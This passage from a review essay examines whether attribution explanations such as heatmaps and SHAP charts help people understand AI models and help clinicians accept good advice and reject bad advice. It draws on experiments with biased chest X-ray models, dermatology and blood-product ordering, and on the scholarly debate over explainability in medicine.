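Whether saliency maps help also depends on whether the AI is right. They helped people understand the AI mainly when it made mistakes, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment, but they helped people classify images only when it was correct. A map can alert someone that a network is relying on the wrong part of an image, but it can also draw a doctor's attention to a disease that isn't there.

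Saliency maps don't show what the network detected in the regions they highlight. Müller found that adding information about the detected concepts is a promising remedy. People did better with this information in all the studies that tested it.

### What people already know

Participants in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' study could have corrected the model because they knew that a one-bedroom flat doesn't need three bathrooms. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue that such knowledge, which they call task-specific intuition, is essential for some kinds of understanding. They distinguish three things a person might want to know about a case: the true answer, the model's answer, and whether the model is wrong.

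An attribution method computes its explanation from the model alone, so the explanation can help people predict the model's answer even if they know nothing about the subject. But once they have seen that answer, the explanation gives them no further information about the correct answer. Chen and colleagues prove this under the assumption that the model's answer already makes the best use of all the information in the model. People without intuition about the subject can then do no better than follow the model.

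Their example is an alien who knows no human language and sorts texts by topic. If a heatmap highlights "basketball" whenever a model answers "sports", the alien can learn to predict the model. But the alien can't tell whether basketball is a sport, so the heatmap doesn't help it find the model's mistakes. A person who sees "Chicago" highlighted as a sign that a hotel review is fake can at least suspect that something is wrong.

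Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 people judged whether someone earned more than \$50,000, based on age and education. A simulated AI gave an answer and highlighted one of the two features. People agreed with the AI 70.6% of the time when the features were called "A" and "B", compared with 54.3% when the features had their real names. Among the 70 people who expected education to matter more than age, agreement was 90.7% when the AI highlighted education and 83.6% when it gave the same answers but highlighted age. This supports the view that people judge explanations by what they already believe. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment doesn't test the proofs directly, because it measured agreement rather than understanding.

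Baer and colleagues' participants were in much the same position as the alien. The proofs do not rule out that a heatmap can help such people predict the AI, and it did help some of them. But the proofs describe what is possible for someone who makes perfect use of the information, and many participants had all the information they needed and still did little better than guessing.

A task that excludes prior knowledge also excludes the main way people use explanations to find errors, which is to compare them with what they already know. The simulated AI's rule was the true rule for the curves, so participants had no errors to find. A doctor who knows the anatomy might learn the rule behind a heatmap faster than these participants did, or might assume a familiar rule and miss the real one. Baer and colleagues propose separately varying whether the AI is correct and whether the explanation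 is correct, to see whether people notice when an accurate explanation reveals bad reasoning.

### Prediction tests and semantic match

Unlike Cinà and colleagues' scores, a prediction test checks the translation hypothesis that the reader actually uses, even if the reader can't put it into words. Suppose a participant in the husky experiment decides that the network relies on the animals' snouts, and so expects it to label the animals correctly. Colin and colleagues chose photographs on which the network was wrong half of the time, so this participant would score about 50%. Someone who had noticed that the network relies on the snow would do much better.

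This works only because the test photographs separate the two hypotheses. If all the wolves had stood on snow and all the huskies on grass, both participants would have scored 100%, just as "tail" and "hind legs" could both pass the test for semantic match.

Prediction tests also need a comparison group. People who never saw a heatmap predicted 78.6% of the leaves correctly by the end, just from studying the network's answers. Without that figure, the 82.4% scored by people who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps would look like strong evidence that they had understood them.

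A high score also doesn't show what the reader believes, since 11 participants predicted well but failed to name Baer and colleagues' rule. Researchers could treat each participant's written rule as a translation hypothesis and check it on thousands of new curves. If a wrong-sounding rule gave nearly the same answers as the real one, the participant had probably described the real rule clumsily. Otherwise, the participant must have used something else to predict the AI, which an interview might uncover.

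## Attribution explanations in clinical decisions

Doctors have to decide things like whether a patient has pneumonia or how much blood to order for an operation, and they rarely need to predict what a model will output. An explanation is useful to them if it helps them follow the model's good advice and reject its bad advice. Researchers disagree about whether attributions do this, and the idea of semantic match came out of that dispute.

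### Whether doctors need explanations

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) call explainable AI a "false hope" for decisions about individual patients. They doubt that current methods can provide the transparency, trust and protection against bias that people expect. Cinà and colleagues summarise the argument as follows: users often can't tell whether the explanation of a single prediction is sensible, so they rely on unwarranted intuition. Ghassemi and colleagues think explanations can be useful in the aggregate, for example when a developer looks for patterns across thousands of them.

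Ghassemi had given further reasons in a 2020 talk, described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*. Experts rated advice as less reliable when they were told it came from an AI, but the advice influenced their decisions as much as it influenced novices'. Being suspicious of an AI therefore did little to protect against its mistakes. Ghassemi would rather tell doctors when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because its training data came from a different population, and reserve explanations for auditing.

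McCoy and colleagues (2021), in *Believing in Black Boxes*, argue that evidence-based care doesn't require explanations. Doctors already use treatments that work for unknown reasons, and they can't fully explain their own judgements either. McCoy and colleagues think an explanation is worth having only if it leads to something else, such as better performance or more trust, and that researchers should focus on testing whether a tool works. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls this kind of reasoning a consistency argument. Some opacity is acceptable under this argument if AI has to meet the same standard of evidence as other medical interventions.

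Rudin would avoid the problem by using models that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules, because they need no separate explanation that could misrepresent them. Rudin also calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, especially for tabular data. For example, Letham, Rudin and others built a stroke prediction model that matched the most accurate algorithms and was as easy to read as the scoring sheets doctors already use. If this holds generally, there is little reason to share McCoy and colleagues' worry about giving up accuracy for transparency when the data are tabular.

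Ghassemi answered this too in the talk, citing Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' finding that people who could see a simple model's weights were worse at noticing its large mistakes. But the difference almost disappeared when the researchers pointed out the unusual cases, so a readable model may do no harm if something else draws attention to those cases.

#### The defence of explanation

Cinà and colleagues accept many of these criticisms but don't think they justify giving up on attribution explanations. They reply to Ghassemi and colleagues that the problem with single predictions mostly concerns images, because named measurements such as glucose give a doctor something to assess. The doctor can also weigh the explanation against other evidence, as doctors already do when a scan suggests an infection but the blood tests don't. A doctor who sees the AI treat a worrying lab result as harmless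 has a reason to distrust that prediction and report the problem.

Cinà and colleagues consider McCoy and colleagues' choice between validation and explanation a false one, because developers should validate every tool anyway. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, and their patients often differ from those in ordinary practice. Explanations could help researchers discard an implausible model before paying for a trial. Cinà and colleagues also reject the comparison between AI and drugs. They compare AI to an X-ray machine instead, which hospitals let only specialists operate because users need to know how it can fail. They want more oversight for AI than for other interventions because it can become unreliable when the incoming data change and can spread to many hospitals quickly.

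They propose training to counter confirmation bias. They point out that many researchers misuse p-values and that nobody takes this as a reason to abandon significance testing. This analogy is weak, since decades of statistics courses haven't stopped people misusing p-values. It is a better argument for further research on explanations than for showing today's explanations to doctors.

Cinà and colleagues and Ghassemi disagree less than it seems. Cinà and colleagues recommend a simple model wherever one is adequate, and they don't think explanation methods are mature enough for guidelines to strictly require them. Ghassemi wants explanations for audits. They still disagree about whether a doctor who looks at one patient's explanation can catch an error that validation missed, and experiments can test that.

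### Heatmaps on scans

Saporta and colleagues (2022) tested whether heatmaps at least point to the right place on chest X-rays. All seven heatmap methods did worse than radiologists, a result also described in Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. For each X-ray, the researchers made one heatmap for each of ten conditions and used a cut-off to turn it into a marked region. They left out pneumonia because doctors don't diagnose it from an X-ray alone. This is another reason to be wary of the CheXNet captions, which went from a highlighted lung to a diagnosis of pneumonia.

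Some clinics were already using heatmaps for quality assurance, according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. When a heatmap highlights the wrong area, a clinic can't tell whether the error comes from the model or the heatmap method.

#### A biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a bad model. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, lab results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be a cause.

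The clinicians judged two cases alone and six with an AI's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from deliberately biased models. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

Clinicians were 73.0% accurate on their own. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them. This difference of about 2 points in favour of heatmaps was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so heatmaps might have reversed more than half of the loss in accuracy or increased it.

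The heatmaps in this experiment did reveal the bias. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe a model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, with explanations that highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. The heatmap only highlighted the bones. To benefit from it, a clinician had to realise that low bone density is a sign of age and conclude that the model was using age to diagnose pneumonia. Jabbour comments that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating.

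This is strong evidence against relying on heatmaps as a safeguard, because the clinicians were the intended users and the explanations pointed to a real fault. But each clinician saw only three biased cases. A doctor who saw heatmaps highlight the bones of every elderly patient for a month might notice the fault.

Heatmaps also added little to neurosurgeons' accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, so there is little good evidence for or against a benefit.

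#### Skin disease

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two larger experiments, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. Ghassemi is one of the senior researchers. Participants saw an AI's prediction and its confidence with no explanation, a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V.

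In the first experiment, 623 laypeople decided whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was always right about ten of them and wrong about two. The table shows the percentage-point change in people's accuracy compared with when they decided without the AI.

| Help | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
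| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The last column makes explanations look helpful, but that depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right with probability p, the overall effect of a Grad-CAM explanation is 9.5p − 15.3(1 − p), which is zero when

p = 15.3 / (9.5 + 15.3) = 0.62

The same calculation gives 0.63 for the prediction alone and 0.61 for the other two. If people behaved the same way with a less accurate AI, all four kinds of help would stop being useful at almost the same level of AI accuracy. The explanations made people follow the AI more but did not make them noticeably better at telling its good advice from its bad. Grad-CAM differed so little from the prediction alone that it may have had no effect.

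In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 cases of skin disease. Their first choice was correct 11.5% of the time without the AI, and their accuracy was 21.5 percentage points higher with it. The gain was largest, at 25.8 points, when they saw only the prediction. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports a gain of 17.7 points with written explanations, which was not significantly different.

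Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that incorrect explanations did not mislead the physicians. Xu suggests that physicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, whereas laypeople use the explanation to form an opinion. But the physicians also rejected much good advice. With the AI's help, their first choice was right about 33% of the time, although the researchers had picked cases on which the AI was right about 79% of the time. Many physicians seem to have listed the AI's suggestion second or third, since the correct diagnosis was among the three diagnoses they gave in about 60% of cases.

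When the AI was wrong, both groups did worse if they had seen its suggestion before making their own diagnosis. This supports requiring clinicians to record a diagnosis first, at least as a way to reduce over-reliance.

Other kinds of explanation may work better than feature attributions. In a radiology experiment, Spitzer (2026) found that physicians were 7.2% more accurate when a language model explained its reasoning step by step than when it gave no explanation. A radiologist can check each written step against the scan, but can't check a heatmap this way.

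### Acceptance and better decisions

Research on tabular clinical data has more often measured whether doctors accept an AI's advice than whether their decisions improve. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had experience ordering blood products before operations. They made a decision, saw an AI's recommendation and decided again. The recommendation came alone, with SHAP values, or with SHAP values and a clinical explanation, with six cases for each format. Clinicians accepted the advice most when it came with a clinical explanation. Those who accepted it more also tended to report more trust and satisfaction and to find the system more usable.

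The experiment did not measure whether patients would have got the right amount of blood. Suppose a surgeon plans to order two units, the AI recommends four, and the explanation persuades the surgeon to order three. This counts as accepting more of the advice, whether the patient needs two units or four. The result does suggest that clinicians want a medical reason for the recommendation, which a SHAP chart alone does not give. But a written reason can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing, as it did for the laypeople in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

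*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Anything that makes people agree with the AI, including an empty explanation, raises accuracy in such a test. The paper acknowledges this limitation and recommends also testing cases in which the advice is wrong.

Ratings are even weaker evidence. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that SHAP-based reports increased their trust in a model that detects abnormal heartbeats. The paper calls this a strong validation of its approach but adds that the survey is not clinical validation. The survey did not test whether the cardiologists would trust the model less when it was wrong.

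Nagendran, Festor and colleagues measured behaviour more directly in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024). They tracked the eyes of 19 intensive-care physicians during simulations in which an AI gave safe or unsafe recommendations with four types of explanation. The physicians looked longer at unsafe recommendations, so they apparently noticed a problem. They didn't look appreciably longer at the explanations for unsafe recommendations, although these might have helped them identify the problem. Their ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how much they looked at them.

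### What clinicians ask for

In *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2025) asked clinicians what they want from AI tools before testing any particular one. All three also co-wrote the defence of explanation. They interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands, in fields from general practice to surgery. The clinicians saw a small example with a SHAP bar chart, a counterfactual explanation (the smallest change to the input that would change the prediction) and a model made of short rules.

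Most participants preferred the bar chart because they could understand it at a glance, but its simplicity made some doubt it. One asked whether the decision was really that simple, and another found it almost unbelievable that a complex decision could be explained so simply. Counterfactuals seemed more informative but raised the question of whether changing a measurement would help the patient or only change the prediction. Rules made the model more believable, though a long list would take too much time to read on a ward.

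About half of the interviewees asked, unprompted, which patients the model was trained on and how it had been validated, and some wanted to see how certain each prediction was. Three of the eight who discussed trust said it would come automatically with testing and certification, as it does with laboratory equipment. These answers fit McCoy and colleagues' position better than the preference for bar charts does. One interviewee separated trust from responsibility and wondered how a doctor could feel comfortable answering for a decision they hadn't reached themselves. A trial showing that the tool works on average wouldn't remove that discomfort.

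The interviews lasted half an hour, and people interested in AI were probably more likely to agree to be interviewed. But a survey of 41 healthcare professionals in *Towards HCXAI*, by Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, had similar results. The respondents ranked clinical validation and freedom from bias above explainability as reasons to trust an AI, though they still wanted explanations.

Preferences also vary with the setting and the format. *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care* (2026) found that clinicians deciding whether to put a patient on a breathing tube rated a heatmap of SHAP values over time most useful. In a study of a cancer-risk tool, *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), medical students and members of the public said they understood and trusted explanations from a simpler attribution method more than those from SHAP. Much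 of the difference came from a preference for text over charts. Other clinicians have strongly preferred written rationales and asked for evidence such as the records of similar patients.

Clinicians may also like an explanation because it agrees with them. Wysocki and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, found that healthcare professionals generally welcomed explanations, but confirmation bias negatively affected a significant group of them. Röber and colleagues warn of the same bias with simple charts, and add that experienced doctors may instead ignore them.

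### Tables and scans compared

These results only partly support Cinà and colleagues' claim that attributions are safer to read for tabular data. Clear labels can matter a lot, as with Jabbour and colleagues' biased model. A chart of named features would have shown the model's reliance on age as a long bar for "age", and a clinician wouldn't have had to infer it from the bones.

*Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models for heart surgery, says SHAP and LIME help teams discuss individual patients and detect implausible behaviour in a model. It also warns that the explanations can be unstable and don't describe causes.

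Whether such charts improve doctors' decisions is a separate question, and the experiments don't allow a fair comparison between scans and tables. The scan experiments gave clinicians wrong predictions and measured the clinicians' accuracy, while the blood experiment, which used tables, measured acceptance. None of these experiments showed the same clinicians flawed models of both kinds. Evidence from outside medicine isn't encouraging. Data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study mostly missed planted errors in a table, and lenders in Bauer and colleagues' study made worse decisions with LIME bars.

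Sensible-looking bars may also reveal little about whether a single prediction is right. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* warns that the features that contribute most to a model's correct predictions may also contribute most to its incorrect ones. Suppose a model is right for 80% of patients, and glucose has the longest bar in 80% of its correct predictions and 70% of its incorrect ones. A doctor who sees glucose at the top should raise the probability that the prediction is right from 80% to only 82% (the odds rise from 4 to 4 × 0.8/0.7 ≈ 4.6). A doctor who finds the chart reassuring will probably become more confident than that. A long bar for an implausible feature, such as the patient's hospital number, would be far more informative.

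Rudin's argument also weakens the case for attributions on tabular data. Attributions are easiest to read on this kind of data, but a simple model is most likely to be accurate enough there, and a hospital with such a model can show doctors the actual rules. Attributions on tabular data are most useful where a complex model is clearly more accurate, which a hospital has to check for each task.

A September 2026 editorial, *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, recommends comparing people's performance with and without explanations while keeping the AI's predictions the same, and measuring whether they accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. Such a trial could settle the question if it included wrong predictions and used both tabular data and scans. For example, doctors could assess the same patients with a model that relies too heavily on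 age, and see that reliance either as a bar labelled "age" or as a heatmap highlighting the bones.
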